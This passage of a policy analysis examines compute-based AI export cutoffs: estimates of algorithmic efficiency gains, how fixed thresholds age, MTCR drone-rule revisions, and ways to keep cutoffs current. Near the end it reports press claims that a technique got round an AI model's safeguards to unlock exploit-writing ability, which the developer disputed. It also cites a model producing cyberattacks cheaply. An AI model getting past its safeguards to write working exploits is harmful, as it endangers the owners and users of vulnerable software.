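Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Few models have taken all the same tests, so the researchers used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They then assumed a simple relationship:

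capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. Comparing larger and smaller models from the same family, which share their methods, gives an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for the same capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

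The calculation's weak point is k, which comes from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama family. The Llama 2 models alone give a g of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20. With statistical error included, g ranges from 1 to 50.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, took a more direct approach. For each level of a combined score from ten benchmarks, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line is the rate at which the compute needed to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the levels is a 16-fold fall per year. A weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, is 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

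The rates for different levels range from 2 to about 30,000. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach the level with the rate of 30,000, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. Training methods can't have improved that much in a week, so the gap mostly reflects how much compute xAI had spent. When a critic raised this, Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and one other heavily trained model. The weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Taking other studies into account, Scher estimates a rate of 20, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 200. The figure of 60 is therefore better read as a plausible fast case than as Scher's best estimate.

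Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 and 2025 papers, revisited the question in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho adds that this guess might change from day to day.

### Gains that grow with scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small language models, with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and removing known improvements. Most improvements saved less than half the compute each. Together they reduced compute by less than a factor of ten, and the saving was about the same at every size tested.

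By contrast, the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saved a greater share of compute in larger runs. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the transformer needed about an eighth of the compute used by the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. To reach a better level, which takes more compute with either design, it needed only one twenty-ninth. A later change in how developers balance a model's size against the amount of training data also saved more in larger runs. When the researchers extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, these two changes accounted for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

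If this is right, much of the measured progress came from developers scaling up a couple of old ideas, and it would have been far slower for anyone who stayed at a small scale. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) supports this with results from a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible. The contest fixes the data and the target accuracy. Comparing its records with the original 2019 GPT-2 gives an efficiency gain of only about 1.6 times a year.

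Epoch AI points out, though, that the paper extrapolates to 10²³ operations from LSTM experiments that used fewer than 10¹⁷. Scale dependence also does little to protect a cutoff at 10²⁶, because a run of 10²⁵ operations should still be large enough to get most of the large-scale gains. It matters more for the fear that efficiency will soon let a hobbyist train a dangerous model on a home computer. The formula predicts that this will eventually happen for any g above 1, but a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1,000 in a huge run may cut it by only a factor of ten in a tiny one.

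### Why the published values differ

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives the range as 3 to 60 times a year. Most of the spread comes from researchers measuring different things. The 2024 estimate near 3 counts only pre-training and is based on how well models predict text. The higher estimates use benchmark scores, which also reflect later training. Developers prepare models for popular benchmarks, so some of the measured gain won't carry over to other tasks.

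Scher also distinguishes catching up from advancing the frontier. Unlike the leader, a company that repeats an existing achievement knows it can be done, may be able to read how, and can train its model on the leader's answers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a similar warning that efficiency gains may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier.

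Better data also explains part of the gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10-fold a year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI doubts that algorithms alone could explain that, since the two models have similar designs, and suspects that most of the improvement came from cleaner and better-targeted training data. Nobody has properly separated the effects of data and algorithms.

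The rate of catching up is the right one to use for an export cutoff. A licensing official wants to know how soon another developer can reach a dangerous capability with less compute, regardless of whether that developer invented a better algorithm, bought better data or copied the leader. This favours values above 3. The case for a value as high as 60 is weak because it depends on how Scher weighted a few very noisy slopes.

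### From 10²⁶ operations to a small data centre

The November 2026 rule lets a data centre offer a Chinese company up to 12,000,000 aggregate TPP without a licence, enough for about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. The time until a capability first reached at 10²⁶ operations falls to that level is

t = ln(10²⁶ / 9.5 × 10²⁴) / ln g

The ratio inside the logarithm is about 10.5, so t is 2.35 divided by ln g.

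| Basis for the rate | g | Time to fall to 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, small models with fixed data | 1.6 | 5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 paper | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 paper | 6 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1 year |
| Scher, median | 16 | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 | 7 months |

The figure of five years is probably too long, since it comes from models far smaller than any the rule is meant to address.

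The company would still need time to train the model. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, it could begin after 2.1 years and finish a year later. If the compute needed fell 60-fold each year, the company would finish sooner by waiting 11 months to start. Training would then need only about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the same chips three months. The company would finish 14 months after the original model appeared, compared with 19 months if it had started at the first opportunity.

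A limit on chips ages in the same way. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a data centre with 758 H100s could do in 2028 what would have taken about 6,800 of them in 2026. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that work requiring 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required about 1,000 in 2024. It concludes that governments must either monitor a growing amount of computing power or monitor a great deal from the start. The price of a given chip speed also falls by a factor of roughly 1.3 each year. A cutoff set in operations doesn't account for price, but the two trends together cut the cost of a given capability almost fourfold each year.

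Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year and have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that pace continued for 2.1 years from 10²⁶, the largest runs would reach about 3 × 10²⁷. The old cutoff would then be about 30 times below the largest runs and, at a g of 3, about ten times above the compute needed by then for the original dangerous capability. It would catch many ordinary commercial models and still miss dangerous ones.

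This explains why experts can disagree about whether to raise or lower the same cutoff. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that one group of researchers has recommended raising the European Union's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ because the frontier has advanced, which makes sense if the aim is to single out the leading models. Barnett argues that governments have to lower a threshold if developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it, which makes sense if the aim is to stop a particular harm.

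### Rockets improve slowly

Rocket designers also find efficiencies, but physics limits them. If we ignore gravity and air resistance while the engine burns, a rocket's final speed is

v = u × ln(M / m)

where u is the speed of its exhaust, M its mass at launch and m the mass left when the fuel has gone. A missile needs a speed of about 1,700 metres per second to fly 300 km. With a typical solid fuel, whose exhaust leaves at around 2,400 metres per second, its launch mass must be 2.03 times its final mass. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen, among the best chemical fuels in use, raise the exhaust speed to about 4,400 and lower the ratio to 1.47. Switching from an ordinary fuel to one of the best therefore cuts the launch mass by about 28%, and a designer can do this only once.

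Lighter structures and better engines have helped more. Germany's V-2 of 1944 weighed about 12,500 kg at launch and carried a one-tonne warhead roughly 320 km. The Soviet Scud-B of the 1960s weighed about 5,900 kg and carried a similar warhead almost as far. The required mass halved in about 20 years, which gives a g of 1.04. Even if designers could sustain that rate, a tenfold reduction would take about 60 years.

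The MTCR assigns missiles to Category I by payload and range rather than launch mass, so a lighter rocket that still carries 500 kg over 300 km stays in the stricter tier. A missile rule built like a training-compute cutoff would control every rocket with a launch mass above, say, 10,000 kg. That rule would have covered the V-2 but missed the Scud. Better rockets can't make the MTCR's 500 kg figure obsolete, though lighter nuclear warheads still can.

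### Compute spent after training

A count of training operations also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. They can often solve harder problems this way without any change to their weights.

Writing a reply takes so little compute compared with training that no training cutoff could reflect the difference between a short reply and a very long one. A standard language model performs about two operations per weight for each fragment of text it writes. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for a reply of 1,000 fragments. Writing a million fragments on one hard problem takes 1,000 times as many operations, but that total, 2 × 10¹⁷, is still only one five-hundred-millionth of a training cutoff of 10²⁶.

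According to Scher, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, and the newer model scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it costs more to use because it writes far longer answers, so part of the apparent saving in training compute was shifted to the user.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that compensates with inference, but doesn't measure this. How much inference can make up for weaker training probably varies a lot by task. Repeated attempts help most when the user can easily check the result, as with a program that either runs or crashes, and less when a wrong answer looks as good as a right one.

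Researchers disagree about whether the cost of inference holds anyone back. Scher thinks it usually doesn't, and cites a study in which a language model produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. A critic replied that today's models are far from catastrophic, and that the cost is large enough to matter for the hardest tasks they can now do. Either way, *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year, with better algorithms accounting for about a factor of three.

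Chip controls partly cover this gap because a shortage of chips limits how much inference a buyer can run. A cutoff for weights does not cover it, because officials classify the model by its training compute and cannot control how much compute the recipient uses to answer each question once the file has left the country.

### Further training and smaller successors

Developers can also build on an existing model. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies several ways to get a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold. Besides using more inference, a developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of other models, or enlarge a trained model and continue training it.

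Improvements made after pre-training can make a model much more capable for little extra compute. Epoch AI collects estimates that each one usually helps as much as multiplying the training compute by 5 to 30. Teaching early models to reason step by step helped about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute on tests of science and mathematics. Scher believes that for most models up to 2025, all training after pre-training added less than 10% to the compute used in pre-training.

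If a developer pre-trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds another 10% to teach it to reason, the count rises to 2.2 × 10²⁵, but on some tests the model performs as though it had used 2 × 10²⁶. Entry 4E091 of the Diffusion Rule would have counted the extra training correctly and still left the model free to export. If the recipient did the extra training after delivery, the count at export would have been only 2 × 10²⁵.

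More training compute doesn't always produce a better model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was still clearly better. It scores 2.65 on the benchmark-based scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. A cutoff set between the two models' training totals would have restricted GPT-4.5 and exempted GPT-5, the more capable model.

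Before GPT-5, each new GPT model had taken roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to stay on that trend. Anyone who had used the trend to predict when a capability would cross a cutoff would have been badly wrong.

The fall was probably temporary. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI hasn't published a total, but 100,000 chips of the B200's speed, running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, would pass 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. Developers still want very large runs, but they have also found other ways to improve a model, and they switch between methods according to cost.

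### Wider access and a moving frontier

Efficiency also helps the companies with the most compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given capability, from a performance effect, in which every developer gets more from the compute it already has. The largest investors therefore tend to reach new capabilities first and may keep their lead while older capabilities spread.

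Suppose a leading company can use 10²⁷ operations to train a model and a follower can use 10²⁵. If efficiency improves tenfold for both, the follower can build what once took 10²⁶ operations and the leader can build what would have taken 10²⁸. The leader still has a hundredfold advantage. If the gains grow with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, the leader's advantage in capability may increase. Distillation and published methods help the follower, and the short lag of open-weight models suggests that they have been effective.

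This reply works where the danger depends on relative strength. If a government wants its armed forces to have better AI than a rival's, an old model in the rival's hands matters less when the government's own model is far ahead. The same is partly true of cyberattacks, if defenders use the stronger model to fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

The few leading companies' head start also supports Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer, because officials can look for a dangerous capability in those companies' models before others catch up.

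But the reply doesn't apply to dangers that begin at an absolute level of capability. A model that can guide a non-expert through making a pathogen is dangerous even if the United States has a better one. In the example above, the follower passed the capability associated with 10²⁶ operations while the gap stayed the same. If the danger began at that level, the cutoff had failed. The missile regime deals with the same kind of danger, because a nuclear warhead can destroy a city whether or not the supplier has better missiles at home.

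Some dangerous systems have never needed much compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) generally favour using compute to govern AI, but in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* they list specialised models with dangerous abilities among the limits of the approach. Gupta and Reddie (2026) give military examples in *The LLM Mirage*. Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of weights, on small computers that Gupta and Reddie estimate have roughly a fourteenth of the power of Nvidia's H200. There is also a Chinese-origin set of images for training software to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied warships. A cutoff aimed at large general-purpose models would have missed uses like these from the first day, so its age makes no difference to them.

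### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues that governing AI with compute thresholds is short-sighted. As Ansari summarises the argument, the thresholds depend on a stable relationship between training compute and capability that the evidence doesn't support, and they don't account for what users and developers do with a model after training. In Hooker's account, more compute doesn't reliably mean more risk. The small military models fit that account, as does the comparison of GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.

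The usual answer to this criticism is that compute is only a first filter. Ansari accepts most of the criticism but still considers thresholds useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look. A filter that flags some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones can still save a regulator much work, as long as a better test follows it.

That answer suits a reporting rule such as Biden's 2023 order. It is a much weaker defence of an export cutoff like entry 4E091. That entry meant a presumption of denial for most foreign companies above the cutoff and usually no review below it, so the cutoff largely determined the outcome.

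Even a true filter has to sit below the point where the danger begins, by a margin that the formula gives. Suppose that point is 10²⁶ operations today and officials want the filter to last five years unchanged. With efficiency gains of 3 times a year, they would have to set it at about 4 × 10²³. With gains of 10 times a year, they would need 10²¹, which is half of Belfield's estimate for GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to write a coherent page. The lower figure is too pessimistic because the gains shrink at small scale, but even a filter at 4 × 10²³ would catch many models that pose no threat.

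## Revising a cutoff after it is in force

In June 1990 a British member of Parliament asked whether the government was considering lowering the MTCR's range and warhead figures. The minister replied that there were "no plans to lower" them (Hansard, 1990). By 2018 the United States was asking members to loosen the rules for large drones. The figures are still the same, and changing them would require all 35 members to agree.

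The United States has instead changed how it applies the figures to its own exports, once in 2020 and twice in 2025.

### The drone proposal of 2018

The Category I figures also cover large drones intended only for border surveillance. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials raised this with the other members in a 2017 paper, and in March 2018 proposed moving drones below a certain maximum speed, other than cruise missiles, into Category II.

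Christopher Ford, then the assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, sets out the reasons in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). He argued that any standard built on fixed technical figures works less well as technology advances. Many modern drones, or unmanned aerial systems (UAS), met the 1987 definition but were an unlikely way to deliver a nuclear weapon. The presumption of denial kept MTCR members out of this market and left it to suppliers such as China, which Ford thought would take less care over who bought the drones. On this view, refusing to sell was bad for non-proliferation as well as for American companies.

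The proposed limit was 800 km/h, which is faster than most surveillance drones and slower than known cruise missiles. American officials defined the speed by existing airworthiness standards so exporters and licensing officials could use the same figure.

Speed helps to separate surveillance drones from cruise missiles, but it has little to do with the original danger of nuclear delivery. A slow drone that can carry 500 kg can still carry a nuclear warhead, though air defences are more likely to shoot it down. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how the speed limit is likely to affect the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

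The members discussed the proposal at nine meetings over more than two years. The United States offered to lower the limit to 700 km/h and to leave stealth drones in Category I. Some governments supported the revised version, but the members never reached consensus. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR* (2020), a speech by Ford, blames at least one participant for opposing anything the United States proposed.

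### The decision to act alone

On 24 July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. It was still promoting its proposal to the other members, which kept the lower limit of 700 km/h. Ford explained that the national policy didn't need the wider gap below cruise missile speeds because it didn't apply to cruise missiles anyway. The governments that had negotiated the lower limit therefore gained nothing from it while the talks were stalled.

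Ford maintained that the policy complied with the MTCR because a presumption of denial is not a ban. A government may export a Category I item if it has a compelling reason, just as a court may convict a defendant it presumes innocent if the evidence is strong enough. The Guidelines leave each decision to the exporting government. But approvals are supposed to come only on "rare occasions", and deciding in advance that a whole class of drones will overcome the presumption is hard to reconcile with that.

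Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, described "great and widespread opposition" among America's closest allies, according to Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*. Ford's account gives the impression of a few stubborn governments. Both may be accurate, since an ally could support changing the shared rule and still object to one member reinterpreting it alone.

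Vann Van Diepen, who had led the US government's work on the regime, had warned in a speech published by CNS (2018), a non-proliferation research centre, that looser drone rules could set a precedent for missiles. Supporters of looser rules argued that drones were taking over the work of piloted aircraft, which the MTCR doesn't cover. Van Diepen pointed out that countries such as China were also using conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles for that work, so a government that accepted the argument for drones would find it hard to reject for missiles.

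Van Diepen also defended the consensus rule. It is frustrating, but it makes members examine a change thoroughly and lowers the risk of unintended consequences. More than a decade earlier, members had rejected another American proposal to remove some drones from Category I, and he thought they had been right. The 500 kg and 300 km figures had also become a general standard for which missiles are a problem, even outside the regime, and that standard is useful only as long as governments keep using the same figures.

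### Partners and fighter aircraft in 2025

On 7 January 2025 the Biden administration allowed case-by-case review of certain Category I missiles, drones and space rockets for partners with strong export controls. Wilson and Swope (2025), in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, welcome the change, arguing that the United States had been stricter than the regime required and had in effect turned a presumption of denial into a policy of denial. It had also discouraged new space rocket programmes even in other member countries, which pushed allies such as South Korea towards Russian suppliers.

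The administration didn't publish a list of qualifying partners. Tom Karako, in the critical history from CSIS, considers this policy broader than the changes made by either Trump administration because it covers missiles as well as drones. But the policy kept the strong presumption of denial, and Karako could not tell whether officials had meaningfully put the policy into practice.

The next change came on 15 September 2025, when the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of piloted fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes an unnamed official who wanted the United States to be the leading drone supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". Reuters reported that the decision could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, large American drones that can carry missiles.

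Van Diepen's warning seems fairly accurate in hindsight. Within seven years of the speech, the United States had loosened its policy on some Category I missiles too. The drone policy didn't necessarily cause the later change, because the Biden administration also wanted to arm its allies against China and Russia. But Karako now uses the argument Van Diepen anticipated, that governments should treat missiles more like ordinary weapons because armies use them that way.

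### Drone rules in 2026

The Commerce Department, which licenses civilian drones, still uses the MTCR figures. In its January 2026 rule, the department acknowledged that controls on drones "have not kept pace" with the commercial market (Federal Register, 2026). The rule lets close allies receive long-range cargo drones and crop-spraying drones under a licence exception, but only if the drones can't carry 500 kg over 300 km. BIS expected the whole rule to reduce licence applications by only about 30 a year.

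The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further in August, when its *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) raised a separate cutoff, for how long a drone can stay in the air, from 30 minutes to three hours. It also dropped a test of whether the drone could fly in strong wind. Controls for missile reasons still begin at a range of 300 km, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS eases export controls on certain unmanned aerial vehicles* (2026).

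The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), also from August, says further reforms to how the United States applies the MTCR "may be appropriate" so that close allies can contribute more.

### The limits on South Korean missiles

The United States and South Korea had a separate missile agreement, whose limits the two governments could change themselves. In 1979, in return for American technology for its missile programme, South Korea agreed to develop only ballistic missiles with a range of up to 180 km and a payload of up to 500 kg. The limits covered what South Korea could build for its own forces, whereas the MTCR covers exports.

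| Date | Maximum range | Maximum payload |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg |
| 1997 or 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg |
| 2017 | 800 km | None |
| 2021 | None | None |

Sources disagree about when South Korea's missile range limit rose to 300 km. Defense News' *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits* (2021) and CSIS give 1997, while Open Nuclear Network's *Termination of the Revised ROK Missile Guidelines* gives 2001 and Yang's *South Korea Regains Missile Sovereignty... 'Monster Missile' Emerges* gives January 2001. The later date seems more likely for the formal revision, because the Carnegie Endowment (2020) connects that revision to South Korea's entry into the MTCR and notes that the new limits matched the Category I figures. Yang also lists a July 2020 revision that let South Korea use solid fuel in space rockets.

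If the 2001 date is right, the first limit lasted about 22 years, the second almost 12 and the third five. The two governments ended the agreement less than four years after the 2017 revision. They changed the limits because North Korea's growing arsenal meant South Korea needed longer-range missiles, not because anyone had reassessed the danger of its having them. Two friendly governments could likewise loosen and then abandon an AI cutoff if they can renegotiate it whenever one of them feels threatened.

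### Five ways to keep an AI cutoff current

If the MTCR's members disagree about changing a figure, it stays the same. That works tolerably for rockets, which improve slowly, but AI training methods improve by a factor of perhaps 3 to 10 a year. Drafters of an AI cutoff therefore need to decide what happens to it when the parties can't agree.

| Method | If nobody can agree on a change |
|---|---|
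| Scheduled review | The cutoff stays the same |
| Delegated power to amend | An agency decides, unless a legislature objects |
| Falling timetable | The cutoff falls as planned |
| Cutoff relative to the frontier | The cutoff follows the largest training runs |
| Expiry unless renewed | The control ends |

**Scheduled review.** A law can require officials to reconsider a cutoff at fixed intervals. Embree and Fein (2026), in *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States*, note that American law requires a review of the US Munitions List, which covers military goods, at least every three years. The Commerce Control List, which covers AI chips, has no such deadline. Three years would be too long for a compute cutoff. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls 27-fold between reviews, and if it improves tenfold a year, 1,000-fold.

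Wilson and Swope want every review of fast-moving technology to consider what foreign companies already sell. That is useful, but a review limited to foreign supply will nearly always favour a looser rule. Officials should also have to estimate the minimum compute now needed to produce the dangerous capability.

**Delegated power.** The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations without a new law. The Commission adopts a "delegated act", and the European Parliament and the governments of the member states then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. This process is slow but manageable. During a six-month wait, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2 at the same rates.

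Under the Act, the threshold should reflect the state of the art, and better algorithms and more efficient hardware are reasons to amend it. These instructions can conflict, since better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and larger leading models are a reason to raise it. The Commission can move the threshold in either direction but has little guidance on which to choose.

The EU threshold is only a presumption, so setting it somewhat wrong does little harm. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. By contrast, Ford's rebuttable presumption let officials approve drones above the MTCR figures but gave them no new reason to refuse anything below.

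The rule could set a falling timetable for the cutoff, such as 10²⁶ operations this year, a third of that next year and so on. Developers would know years ahead which models will need a licence, and officials wouldn't have to make the case for lowering the cutoff every year. But the drafters would have to forecast the rate of efficiency gains, and experts disagree about that rate even for past years.

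The cutoff could be set relative to the frontier, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. This suits a government that wants to preserve a lead. But developers often keep their compute totals secret, so a company might not know whether its model needs a licence, and a rival's new model could suddenly change the answer.

**Expiry unless renewed.** BIS already has a class of temporary control-list entries that lapse after a year unless it extends them. In January 2020 it used one for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images, and it extended the entry a year later. An expiry date forces officials to justify a control if they want to keep it. It would also have removed the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced cutoff for model weights much sooner.

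Controls can also outlast the law that created them. The main American law on dual-use exports lapsed in 2001, but presidents kept its controls in force by renewing a declaration of national emergency every year until Congress passed a new law in 2018.

### Three cutoffs from 2024 to 2028

Invented but realistic figures show how a fixed, a falling and a relative cutoff would differ. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ operations with the methods of 2024, and that efficiency improves threefold a year. Four developers each train one model a year:

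- The leader's training runs grow fivefold each year.
- The follower always uses a twentieth of the leader's compute.
- A small company uses 2 × 10²⁴ operations every year.
- A video company uses 10²⁵ operations every year, on a model that can only make videos and never gains the dangerous capability.

The fixed cutoff stays at 10²⁶ operations, the unit for all figures below. The falling cutoff starts at the same level and is divided by three each year. The relative cutoff is a tenth of the leader's compute.

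| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the dangerous capability | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Leader | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Follower | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Fixed cutoff | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Falling cutoff | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
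| Relative cutoff | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

Eight of the 20 models have the dangerous capability: the leader's from 2025, the follower's from 2026 and the small company's in 2028.

| Cutoff | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 of 8 | 0 of 12 |
| Falling | 8 of 8 | 2 of 12 |
| Relative | 4 of 8 | 2 of 12 |

The fixed cutoff misses the follower's model in 2026 and the small company's in 2028. It does fairly well here because the example has only one small company. In reality, far more developers would be working with 10²⁴ operations than with 10²⁷, so the fixed cutoff would miss more models each year.

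The falling cutoff catches every dangerous model, along with the video models of 2027 and 2028. This result assumes that the drafters guessed the rate of efficiency gains correctly. If the true rate were tenfold a year, 11 of the models would be dangerous and the cutoff would miss three of them. If the drafters had planned for tenfold gains and the true rate were threefold, the cutoff would catch seven of the 12 harmless models.

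The relative cutoff covers the leader every year but never the follower. By 2028 it is about 2,000 times the compute needed for the dangerous capability. Such a cutoff might satisfy a government that only wanted to protect the leader's advantage, but it would be a poor way to keep a weapons-related capability from spreading.

### When the cutoff has to fall and rise

The example so far assumes that every developer keeps its weights private. If the follower instead publishes its models, anyone could download one with the dangerous capability from 2026 onward. The falling cutoff would still identify the closed models that have this capability, but refusing to export them would no longer keep it from anyone.

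The two-bound test for supercomputers applies here too, but the lower bound rises over time and the upper bound falls. The upper bound is the compute that the dangerous capability needs. The lower bound is the compute of the best published model, assuming everyone's methods are equally good. In 2024, any cutoff between 2 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ passes the test. In 2025, the cutoff has to be between 10²⁵ and 3.3 × 10²⁵. In 2026, no cutoff would pass, because it would have to be above 5 × 10²⁵ and no higher than 1.1 × 10²⁵.

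If the upper bound starts out R times higher than the lower one, the room between them lasts for

t = ln R / ln(s × g)

years, where s is the yearly growth in the compute of published models and g the yearly gain in efficiency. Here R is 50, s is 5 and g is 3, so the room runs out after 1.4 years. Starting with ten times as much room would add only about 10 months. No schedule for revising the number can help after that, because no number passes the test.

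The MTCR faces milder versions of the same two pressures. Lighter warheads are a reason to lower the payload figure, while the spread of drones is a reason to loosen the rules. Members have not changed the figure, but the United States has relaxed the resulting restrictions for particular drones and buyers.

A drafter of AI controls could go further and use two cutoffs. Exporters would need a licence for models above the higher cutoff and would only have to notify the government about models between the two. The lower cutoff would fall as methods improved, and the higher one would rise with the best published model. In the example, the 2026 figures would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ for notification and just over 5 × 10²⁵ for a licence. Notification wouldn't stop the original capability from spreading, but officials would learn which foreign customers were receiving these models. Officials would have to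 justify the higher cutoff by the newer dangers that only the leading models pose.

A regulator can also release the harmless part of a controlled group by adding a second test, as the United States tried to do with drone speed. An AI rule could exempt models that only make videos and set a much lower cutoff for models trained on biological data. China did something similar when it revised its drone controls in October 2026. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, reports in a state-run newspaper that the changes tighten controls on some higher-risk drones and related items and ease exports of products now in wide civilian use. They took effect on 18 November, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The drawback is that sellers will design products to pass the second test, and each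 exemption gives other companies a reason to ask for their own.

The remaining option is to let the cutoff end. A rule could end the licence requirement for a given danger 90 days after officials find that anyone can download an equally dangerous model. The 90 days would give officials time to check the finding and warn the people who have to prepare defences. Catch-all controls would stay in force, so an exporter would still need a licence to help a customer it knew was building weapons of mass destruction.

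## Using measured capability instead of compute

The United States first restricted foreign access to particular AI models on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two Claude models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials were reacting to what they thought the finished models could do, much as MTCR members control missiles according to what they can do, but they published no test or cutoff.

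### The order of 12 June

BIS can send a single company a confidential letter requiring a licence for exports that wouldn't otherwise need one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the June order took this form and also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

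The government gave its reasons only in general terms. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, describe a worry that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could misuse advanced models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), citing press reports, adds that an American company had warned officials about a way around the safeguards. The bypass supposedly gave users full access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

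Anthropic disputed this the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, this had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such techniques, so the same standard would halt every new release. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Outsiders can't check this account because neither side published the evidence.

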